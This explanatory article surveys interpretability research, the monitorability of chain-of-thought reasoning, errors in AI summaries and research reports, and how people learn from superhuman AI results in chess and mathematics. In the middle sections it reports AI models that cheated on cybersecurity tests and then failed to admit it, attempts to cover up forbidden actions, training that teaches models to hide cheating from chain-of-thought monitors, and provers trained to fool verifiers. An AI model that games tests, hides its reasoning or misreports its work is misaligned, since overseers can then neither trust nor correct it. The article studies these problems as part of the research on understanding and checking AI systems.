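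Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, made that objection. According to IBTimes UK, he found the work interesting but thought it defined a single meaning too loosely and did not significantly change the overall picture. The objection is reasonable, since an inventive observer can find a phrase to fit almost any set of examples. A phrase is more convincing if it predicts examples the observer hasn't seen.

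Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attempt this test in Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fired from random passages with 95% accuracy. A model could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection. However, random passages are an easy comparison. Distinguishing a text about the Titanic from a cake recipe requires a much less exact description than distinguishing it from a text about another shipwreck. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons really do have several unrelated meanings.

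A neuron's effect on a model's answer can show what seemingly unrelated inputs have in common. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that was active on questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it made the answer "John" more likely (the program is called John the Ripper). An automatic description based on the neuron's inputs did not mention John. Across the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

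This work makes it likely that neurons are much easier to interpret than researchers believed in 2023. But a person who can read the neurons may still not understand the model. Hindustan Times reports another of Nanda's concerns, that a neuron may have an entirely different role when it acts with others. A harmless-looking neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a dangerous plan when active together with one for socks, and neither label would reveal this.

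### Too many readable parts

Even perfect labels would leave far too much to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models each need per token. The researchers switched off all but the most active neurons and looked for the smallest number they could keep while the model's prediction error stayed within 2.9% of normal. That limit was the increase in error that Tigges and colleagues had found when they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the specialised neurons in their model.

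| Gemma 3 model | Share of neurons needed | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest (270 million parameters) | 37.9% | About 14,000 |
| Largest (27 billion parameters) | 21.5% | About 286,000 |

The larger model uses a smaller share of its neurons, but it has 36 times as many. The number of neurons needed per token also rose with size in the other three families of standard models that inneratom-ai tested, by a factor of between 1.4 and about six.

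If each of the 286,000 neurons had an accurate ten-word description, the descriptions for one token would total 2.86 million words and take more than eight days to read without a break. Describing the links between neurons would take far longer, since 286,000 neurons form about 41 billion pairs. If 3% of the neurons had no good description, more than 8,000 would remain unexplained for each token.

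Particular behaviours may depend on far fewer neurons. In one study, about 100 were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. Small sets of neurons also handled steps like finding the state that contains a city, and the researchers could change the model's answer by changing those neurons. So a short account of one behaviour can be faithful once someone has chosen the behaviour and found the neurons responsible.

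Cammarata expects a network's size to become an advantage as researchers label more of it. He compares the work to a crossword, in a passage quoted by thezvi, because each answer restricts the ones around it. Larger models also tend to have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. Size may well make labelling faster and more accurate, but someone who wants to know why an agent changed a ledger entry needs a few relevant sentences, and labelling the whole network would still leave the problem of choosing them.

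### Starting with the problem

Two leading research groups have moved away from trying to map whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team shifted over the previous year from ambitious reverse engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". The team now chooses practical safety problems where it can contribute most, and measures progress by experiment. Under this approach, an explanation that looks convincing has little value if it doesn't help with the problem.

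Anthropic's team has made a similar change. For years its main aim was to break models down into interpretable parts and describe how those parts work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning, and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

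Written reasoning is becoming a less useful record of a model's thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey argues that investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time, which its activations may help to show.

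A common tool for this kind of work is a linear probe, which reduces a set of activations h to one score:

score = w · h + b.

Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b by training on examples with known answers. For the bookkeeper, they could collect cases where an agent read an amount from an invoice and cases where it guessed. The probe could then mark the ledger entries the agent had probably guessed. This takes very little computing and gives the bookkeeper a short list of entries to check instead of a description of the network.

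The probe may have learned to detect something other than guessing, such as whether the invoice was blurred. Testing it on blurred invoices whose amounts the agent had looked up elsewhere would help show this. Most of its warnings could also be false if guesses were rare, as with the filters used to monitor dozens of agents.

Another method that uses few resources converts activations in the middle of a network directly into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that an improved version, the J++ lens, reveals the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning more reliably than its predecessors. On the Dallas prompt, a successful reading would include "Texas". An investigator gets that word without building a graph, but doesn't learn how the model arrived at it or whether the answer depended on it.

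More elaborate tools have given disappointing results, which has strengthened the case for simple ones. *Methodological disaster zone* notes that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a test of how well methods detect and control concepts in a model. It also mentions the wider criticism that advanced interpretability methods are often no better than simple data analysis.

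Cammarata objects to starting with a concept like deception because the concept may be too crude. Several smaller mechanisms probably contribute to deceptive behaviour, and researchers may not discover them without examining the network in detail. A probe also detects only what its designers chose to look for. One trained to detect guessed amounts would not show that the agent had begun to favour a particular supplier. A verbaliser's text might mention the supplier, and a complete map of the network should include the neurons involved, but in both cases someone would have to find the relevant lines among millions.

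## Can AI systems be trusted to write the explanations and summaries?

A language model is the obvious tool for finding a few relevant lines among millions. It can shorten a long text to a paragraph, rewrite the paragraph for a newcomer and answer follow-up questions within seconds and at little cost. Readers can then ask for details that a fixed summary may have left out. Asking follow-up questions was the most common use of chatbots for news (42%) in a 2026 Reuters Institute survey, ahead of summaries (34%), according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*.

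But people who need a summary usually don't have time to check it against the original. The bookkeeper can at least look up a claim in the agent's summary, but has no clue where to look for something the summary leaves out.

### Summaries that are broader than their sources

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured whether summaries drew broader conclusions than the original texts, an error readers could easily miss. They collected 4,900 summaries that ten language models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people or things without a number or limit, used the present tense, or recommended an action. One abstract reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo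 over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option".

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. Far more of the summaries did, and asking the models not to introduce inaccuracies usually made this worse:

| Model | Broad conclusions, simple request | Broad conclusions, request for accuracy |
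|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

The measure counts minor and serious changes equally. DeepSeek's summary of a study on weight-loss surgery counted as too broad because it changed "was associated" to "is associated", which would mislead few readers. The table therefore probably overstates how often a summary would mislead a doctor.

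The comparison with human writers is more informative because it applies the same standard to both. Experts had already summarised the 100 full articles for a medical newsletter, and their conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts'. This doesn't mean that broad conclusions were five times as common. For example, if 40% of the experts' summaries had contained one, the same odds ratio would imply that about 76% of the AI summaries did.

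Peters and Chin-Yee found that setting a model's temperature to zero instead of 0.7 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses when it chooses words, and many chat products don't let users change it.

### News answers and research reports

A larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), tested answers to questions about current events. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC worked on it with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. Journalists from these organisations assessed nearly 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They checked each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, and whether it separated opinion from fact.

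The EBU and BBC reported that 45% of the AI-generated answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included attributing false claims to a broadcaster. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* adds that 20% had major accuracy errors, such as invented or outdated details. Gemini did much worse than the other assistants, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

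The journalists were assessing products that compete with their employers for readers, which may have made them stricter, but they also knew the subject well enough to notice errors that an ordinary reader would miss. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports that a Polish research organisation repeated the test and presented similar results in January 2026.

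These assistants have since been replaced, but tests of later models also find problems. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The material ranged from very long documents to European laws in 24 languages. Three people rated each summary without knowing who or what had written it. They ranked the human summary above any given model's between 66% and 90% of the time. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher out of five for faithfulness and informativeness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than those of GPT-5.4 and Claude for coherence. A reader without the original can judge coherence, where the models did best, but not faithfulness.

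Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested more recent systems on a harder job, which was to search for sources and write a report with citations. They looked for "smoothing", meaning conclusions that are firmer or broader than the cited sources justify. For each main conclusion, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support, and another searched for limits and contrary evidence. A judge model then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. On one of the four sets of questions, with more than 400 conclusions per system, the results for four of the seven systems were:

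| System | No smoothing (1) | Material smoothing (3 or more) | Severe smoothing (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 37% | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19% | 52% | 4% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 2% | 93% | 35% |

A report by Claude Opus 5.5 contained about seven main conclusions, so a typical reader would read three or four materially overstated ones. Singha Roy and colleagues attribute this partly to limited reading, since Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. But Luna overstated its conclusions less than most other systems, so something else must explain much of the difference between systems.

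Models do better when the question is narrow. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested them on papers about microbes that may cause cancer. It concludes that the output of leading models is accurate enough for researchers to use when gathering evidence from many papers, though smaller models made more mistakes. GPT-5 sometimes applied criteria too rigidly and did not mark them as met when all the experts did. This fits with what Liu and colleagues found, that human summaries were more reliable, particularly for claims that needed reasoning or synthesis. The bookkeeper has more reason to trust a summary that states the amount on one invoice than one that concludes all 41 changes were routine.

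### A model's account of its own reasoning

When an agent explains its own work, there is no separate document to check the explanation against. The closest substitute is the chain of thought. This text can contribute to the model's reasoning, because each word the model writes becomes input for the words that follow. But the model doesn't have to write down everything it computes.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes the process a model followed from the influences on its answer. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent compares quotes from two suppliers. It may accurately record every price and delivery date it looked up, but leave out that it preferred one supplier because of an old email from the owner praising that supplier. The account of the process is faithful, but the bookkeeper doesn't know why the agent made its choice.

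Researchers can test for hidden influences on a model's answer by adding a hint, such as a suggested answer, to a hard question. If the model changes its answer but its chain of thought never mentions the hint, the chain of thought has left out a cause. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes six tests of how much a chain of thought reveals, some of which add influences in this way. In each, a second model reads the chain of thought without the final answer and predicts something about the first model's behaviour, such as whether it will claim to have finished a task despite missing information.

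*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways training can widen the gap between a model's written reasoning and the computation behind its answer. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, it may learn to keep cheating without mentioning it. The same can happen by accident if the software that grades answers is also given the reasoning. Even if the software grades only the final answer, habits the model learns for writing answers can spread to its reasoning, because the same network writes both.

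Asking a model afterwards what it did is not a reliable check. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, five leading models all broke the rules of some cybersecurity tasks, and when asked, they acknowledged this less than half the time (Help Net Security, *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, 2026).

The Institute also tracks how well people and software can follow what models do. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The Institute also found that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out the steps, as 凤凰网科技's Chinese-language *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) explains. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability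 to better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and predicts that chains of thought will become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable.

Users often don't see the chain of thought. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives customers only summaries of its models' reasoning. Anthropic offers a model-written summary as one of its display options, and its Fable and Mythos models omit the reasoning by default. The chain of thought may already leave out part of the model's computation, and a summary may leave out or alter more.

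### Training a model to write solutions people can check

Developers could instead train models to write explanations that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first rewarded a model only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on the original model's solutions.

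The training method is a game between two models from the GPT-4 family. The prover writes solutions, and the verifier, which used about a thousandth as much computing power in its pretraining, scores how likely each one is to be correct. A prompt tells the prover to play one of two roles. The "helpful" prover tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, while the "sneaky" prover tries to write wrong ones that it accepts. Each round has two stages:

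1. The researchers train a fresh copy of the verifier on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, including those from provers in earlier rounds.
2. They then train the prover in both roles against that verifier.

In the version that worked best, the prover's reward for a solution was

c × r × (v − v̄)

if the verifier's score v was above v̄, the average for the prover's attempts at that problem in the same role, and −1 otherwise. Here c is +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one, and r is +1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky one. A sneaky prover therefore gains 0.4 for a wrong solution that scores 0.4 above average, and loses 0.4 for a correct solution with the same score.

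The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler over time. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. By the third, it had made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, which made the father 75 with no mistake in the arithmetic. The next verifier trained on errors like these, so the same trick stopped working.

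After several rounds, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as those of the original model, even though the helpful prover solved many more problems. However, it gained only half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives final accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained for correctness. People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, but this finding comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. If the effect is real, the same training also produces a model that is good at misleading people.

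Training became unstable when the verifier was a tenth of the usual size. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool, perhaps because the prover could easily anticipate its mistakes. If a small verifier is a reasonable stand-in for a person, the instability suggests that the method may stop working once a system is far more capable than the people who check it.

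Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a model could keep its reasoning separate from the proof it shows to others. Kim and Lee developed this idea with two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator rewrites its solution in a form that a verifier can check. The solver was right on 57.0% of 1,024 test problems, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. A single prover trained by a method close to the older one was right on only 22.3%. However, Kim and Lee used small models that were already old in 2026, and they didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

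Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it reaches the same final answer as the solver. The translation can get there by a completely different route, so it doesn't necessarily show what the solver computed. This hardly matters for a mathematics problem, because a valid proof is valid however the model found the answer. It also hardly matters when the agent reverses a payment and shows the bookkeeper two invoices with the same number. But if the bookkeeper wants to know which payments the agent will reverse next month, a sound justification that the agent never used could be misleading.

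### Links from claims to sources

The simplest safeguard is to link every claim to its source, which makes checking easier, especially if the link opens the exact passage instead of a 40-page document. But some links fail, and a toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with their study lists problems such as invented sources, wrong attributions and sources that readers can't easily open.

Good links to sources help only the people who follow them. The Decoder reports that in the Reuters Institute survey, 4% of people said they always or often click through from chatbots to the original sources, compared with 19% for search engines. The 4% is a share of all respondents, many of whom rarely get news from chatbots, so regular users may click through more often.

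A reader who does follow a link can still be misled, because a source may support a claim that the evidence as a whole doesn't. In an example from Singha Roy and colleagues, a research agent concluded that one way of building image generators looked more promising than another. A paper it cited reported that people preferred images from the first kind, but a table in the same paper showed that the first kind did worse on a standard test. A reader who found the supporting passage would have no reason to look for the table. Links also don't help readers notice omissions, because a missing claim has no link.

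### A second model as checker

A second model can read every source in full, which few people will do, but the errors it finds depend on what it checks for. Many automatic checkers test only whether the cited evidence supports a claim, so they would probably pass the conclusion about image generators. Singha Roy and colleagues could detect this kind of error because one of their agents had to look for evidence against each claim. However, that agent searched only the documents the report cited, so it would have missed contrary evidence in other studies.

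A checker can also be too strict if it has too few sources to check against. In tests by Liu and colleagues, human summaries of science papers scored below the models' average when the checker accepted only facts found in the paper. The human summaries scored higher when the checker could also consult outside sources, because the writers had added accurate background. The stricter rule is still usually right for the bookkeeper, because including a fact about a supplier that the agent never looked up is a mistake in a summary of the agent's work, even if the fact is true.

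The checker may also have the same weaknesses as the writer. Liu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models give higher scores to text resembling their own, so they excluded each model's ratings of its own summaries. Using a checker from another developer avoids some of this bias, but models trained on similar text can still make the same mistakes. If both models misread the same kind of handwritten 7, their agreement adds no real evidence that the reading is correct.

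### Predicting the next answer

Researchers can test an explanation by measuring whether it helps readers predict what the system will do with new inputs. This tests more directly whether the explanation describes how the system behaves, which links and checkers do not show. Suppose the agent reports that it holds invoices without an order number. Researchers could show this explanation to one of two groups of bookkeepers, then ask both what the agent will do with 50 new invoices. If the group that saw the explanation is right 85% of the time and the other group 60%, the explanation has improved predictions by 25 percentage points. The invoices have to be new because an explanation of an old decision usually reveals the decision.

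An explanation can pass this test and still name the wrong cause, just as some people predicted a feed's ranking well with the wrong rule. The agent might be holding invoices because they come from new suppliers, who happen to be the ones that leave out order numbers. To catch this, the test has to include invoices on which the two rules disagree, so someone has to think of the other rule beforehand. A random sample of invoices is also likely to miss rare behaviour.

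Good predictions don't show that the agent's decisions are right, either. An explanation passes if it lets the bookkeeper foresee what the agent will do, even when the agent is making a mistake. The result also depends on who makes the predictions. *The First Few Tokens Matter* uses another model as the reader in its tests. This costs little and can show that the relevant information is somewhere in the text, but a person with five minutes to read it might not find that information.

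## Can people be taught what a superhuman system knows?

A chess player can use a computer's move without understanding it, and can verify it by having the computer play out the replies. To understand the move, the player has to recognise another position where the same idea works and find the move there without the computer. When people made all the discoveries, somebody usually had to understand an idea to find it. AI systems have now produced results that people can use and verify before anyone understands them.

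### Lessons from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

The researchers first checked whether AlphaZero was likely to have concepts that human players lack. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, then counted the independent directions in which the activations varied, as a rough measure of the number of concepts. In one late layer, they counted 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters' games. The counts for the board positions themselves were almost equal (728 and 730), so the difference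 probably arose inside the network.

The search for particular concepts had four stages:

1. **Choosing positions.** The researchers took two versions of AlphaZero, one 75 points stronger than the other on the Elo rating scale, and kept positions where the two preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training.
2. **Finding a direction.** AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared the continuation it chose with worse ones and looked for a direction v in the activations such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step. Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the better and worse continuations. They preferred directions that involved few neurons. If AlphaZero's plan was to avoid something, they reversed the inequality.
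3. **Testing whether a network could learn it.** They found an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than a fifth of the positions showing the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. **Testing whether it was new.** They tried to rebuild each remaining direction from patterns in human games and from patterns in AlphaZero's games. If AlphaZero's patterns didn't consistently give the smaller error, they dropped the concept. This removed another 27.1%.

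About 17 out of 1,000 candidate ideas would remain. The grandmasters therefore saw only ideas that another network had learned from examples, and the results don't show whether people could learn the rest.

One puzzle illustrates such an idea. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural way to develop the piece. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The bishop ended up on the same square, but the pawn's advance had weakened the black king's position. White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad exchange, and still be better off, whereas White would be losing without the pawn's advance.

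Each grandmaster tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no written explanations, and nobody told them which concept each puzzle illustrated.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

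All four improved, and their combined success rate rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small. The average implies a total gain of 11 puzzles, and with eight rises, three ties and two falls, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3. The gain is still unlikely to be pure luck, but it is less certain than reported.

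The study also had no comparison group. The players may have improved because the second set of puzzles was easier, or because they had only learned to look for strange moves. Including a group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would help test these explanations. The researchers made a similar comparison with the network they trained, but not with people. They describe the human test as a proof of concept.

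The concepts were hard to put into words even after the test. Schut and colleagues found links between one new concept and familiar ones, such as controlling space and recapturing pieces, but acknowledge that it isn't immediately clear what the puzzles illustrating it have in common. A grandmaster might therefore learn to use the concept in new positions without being able to explain it to a pupil.

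Go offers evidence from many more players. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players, and its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The moves improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried new moves more often, and new moves became associated with better play. Some of this improvement could be memorisation, since a professional can copy a program's opening without understanding it, but the results show that people can at least use a superhuman system's discoveries.

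### Teaching a strategy in words

The grandmasters learned from examples and already knew a lot about chess. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether written explanations could teach a strategy to ordinary people. The title refers to AI researcher Donald Michie's standard that a system must help people perform better on new problems than they would after learning on their own.

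Participants had to find one faulty gate in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. A good first test rules out about half the possible faults whatever its result. With eight suspect gates, a test that splits them four and four provides 1 bit of information, while one that splits them one and seven provides 0.54 bits. Participants scored 1 for the best available test and 0 for one that revealed nothing.

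A logic-based learning program worked out the strategy, and several language models turned it into plain English. Three models, two of which had also written explanations, scored the explanations. The researchers chose the final ones from the top quarter after checking them for mistakes. Some high-scoring explanations had a critical error because they did not account for the structure of the circuit.

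The analysis covered 144 people, who all practised with feedback on their answers. Of these, 62 also read the language models' explanations, 42 also read short explanations by experts, and 40 had no written explanation. Everyone then chose which test to run first in 15 new problems about circuits, blocked water pipes and searches through ordered lists. The three groups did not differ significantly on any kind of problem (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41).

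The researchers also looked separately at the 56 people who had done best on their first problem. On circuits, those who read the experts' text outscored those given no explanation by about one standard deviation, while those who read the language models' text did no better than those given no explanation. This is weak evidence, because the groups had an average of only about 19 people and the comparison was exploratory. But it fits how the texts differed, since the experts' text was brief and focused on the main rule, and the models' text was longer.

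The AI judges rated the language models' explanations above the fixed templates used in earlier studies, even though those templates had helped people learn. A high score from an AI judge was therefore a poor predictor of whether an explanation would teach anyone. The explanations came from early-2025 models, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer models may write better ones.

### Short results that were hard to find

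Mathematicians can now check a proof without following its argument. They can write it in Lean, a programming language in which software accepts a step only if it follows from what came before. People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant to prove.

Some AI results are so short that people can verify them by hand. The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, concerned maps that use polynomials to turn one set of numbers into another. If such a map can be reversed in the neighbourhood of every point, the conjecture held, it can be reversed everywhere. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, refuted it in three dimensions using the company's model Claude. The counterexample turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

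(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone who knows school algebra can check that the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it can't be reversed everywhere. A short calculation shows that the map's Jacobian determinant is always −2, which means the map can be reversed near every point.

None of this explains why such a map exists. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it looked like a "massive miracle". The determinant for a typical map of this degree would contain up to 1,329 terms besides the constant, but here they all cancel.

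Two days after the announcement, Tao gave an explanation based on multiplication. A cubic such as (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) is the product of a linear and a quadratic polynomial in three different ways, because any of the three brackets can be the linear factor, so the product alone doesn't reveal which pair produced it. But someone who knows roughly what the pair was can tell which root belongs to the linear factor, provided the two factors share no root. Multiplication can therefore be reversed near any such pair but not across all pairs at once, as the counterexample requires. Tao then restricted the pairs to a set that can be described by three ordinary coordinates. He could verify this last step by calculation, but had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

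Other mathematicians made progress just as quickly. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) credits Gallagher with an infinite family of counterexamples the day after the announcement and Speyer with a geometric explanation three days later. By 30 July, Gao had extended that explanation to every dimension above two, with Claude's help on the proofs and the writing. Constructing new examples is good evidence of understanding, much like solving a new chess puzzle. In September, *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) gave a simpler method for finding a counterexample.

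The invariant subspace problem also had a short answer that was hard to find. In a space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation that uses complex numbers maps at least one line into itself. A Hilbert space is a space in which lengths and angles make sense, and it can have infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space similarly maps some closed subspace into itself, apart from zero and the whole space.

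According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), mathematicians proved in 1954 and 1973 that the answer to the invariant subspace problem was yes for important classes of operators. In 2013 two mathematicians announced a proof that it was always yes, but others found a gap within days. An internal Claude model found a counterexample on 14 November 2026, which showed that the answer was no, and Anthropic published it in a five-page paper on 2 December.

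The paper builds the operator as the limit of simpler ones on larger and larger finite spaces. It then assumes that the operator maps some other closed subspace into itself and derives a contradiction. Claude had a construction to start from, which it had read nine days earlier in an OpenAI result on a related but easier problem. The paper's length is a poor guide to how hard the idea was to find or how long it takes to understand. Most people could read five pages of ordinary prose in about ten minutes, but the three-line Jacobian counterexample occupied experts for days.

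Anthropic also published a version in Lean, which differs slightly from the paper. For example, the two describe the limit differently, and no software confirms that they state the same theorem. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent check four days after publication. The auditors ran the proof through three checkers, traced the formal statement back to its definitions, and confirmed that it matched the original problem.

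### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, describes how prime numbers become rarer along the number line. Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026, but they published the proof only as Lean code. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that the proof has 17.4 million lines in 175,187 files. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about five and a half years to read it without a break. The day after publication, the organisations behind Lean and its main library confirmed that the statement and the proof were correct.

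Alpöge could not fully explain the proof either. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he chose the approach but was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. He warned that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". Brian Conrad of Stanford University thought it was outrageous to release a proof in that state. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended the release because mathematicians could now begin to study the proof.

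Almost nobody had doubted the hypothesis. Mathematicians had already derived many results by assuming it was true, and they hoped a proof would give them new ideas to use elsewhere. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said that they "really wanted to know why it was true".

Mathematicians began studying the code at once. By 22 November Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had written a 265-page guide with the help of AI, though a central step relied on 13 assumptions that the guide didn't prove. Three days later, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, an Anthropic team working with Claude had cut the proof to 76,000 lines and written a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein has since explained the main argument in 15 steps. Other projects have produced accounts of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, but AI wrote much of them and nobody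 has independently reviewed them in full.

Most of the original length was evidently unnecessary. Something similar happened with an OpenAI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Superinteressante reports that the published paper was 49 pages long, and that a few weeks later Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University summarised the argument in half a page. The shorter Lean proof still has 76,000 lines, so it is easier to search but doesn't necessarily explain the main idea.

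A long proof can be hard to absorb even when a person wrote it. Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, wrote a 940-page manuscript on the Riemann hypothesis without AI, and Conrad spent months examining it.

These examples probably make understanding look faster than it usually is. The Jacobian and Riemann results were famous enough that leading mathematicians put other work aside. OpenAI released 377 mathematical results at once in October 2026, and most of them will have far fewer readers. Verification is also speeding up. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of that theorem in 11 days, a job that mathematicians had expected to take years.

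### Why AI proofs are hard to read

Part of the difficulty may come from how AI systems build proofs. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares how far human and AI proofs go back for the earlier results they use. The average distance was 111.2 for AI and 86.3 for people. An AI proof may therefore rebuild an argument from basic facts where a mathematician would cite a familiar theorem. A specialist can treat that theorem as one chunk, so the longer argument, though just as valid, gives the reader more to hold in mind. This may be one reason AI proofs seem less intuitive, though the comparison doesn't measure how well people understand them.

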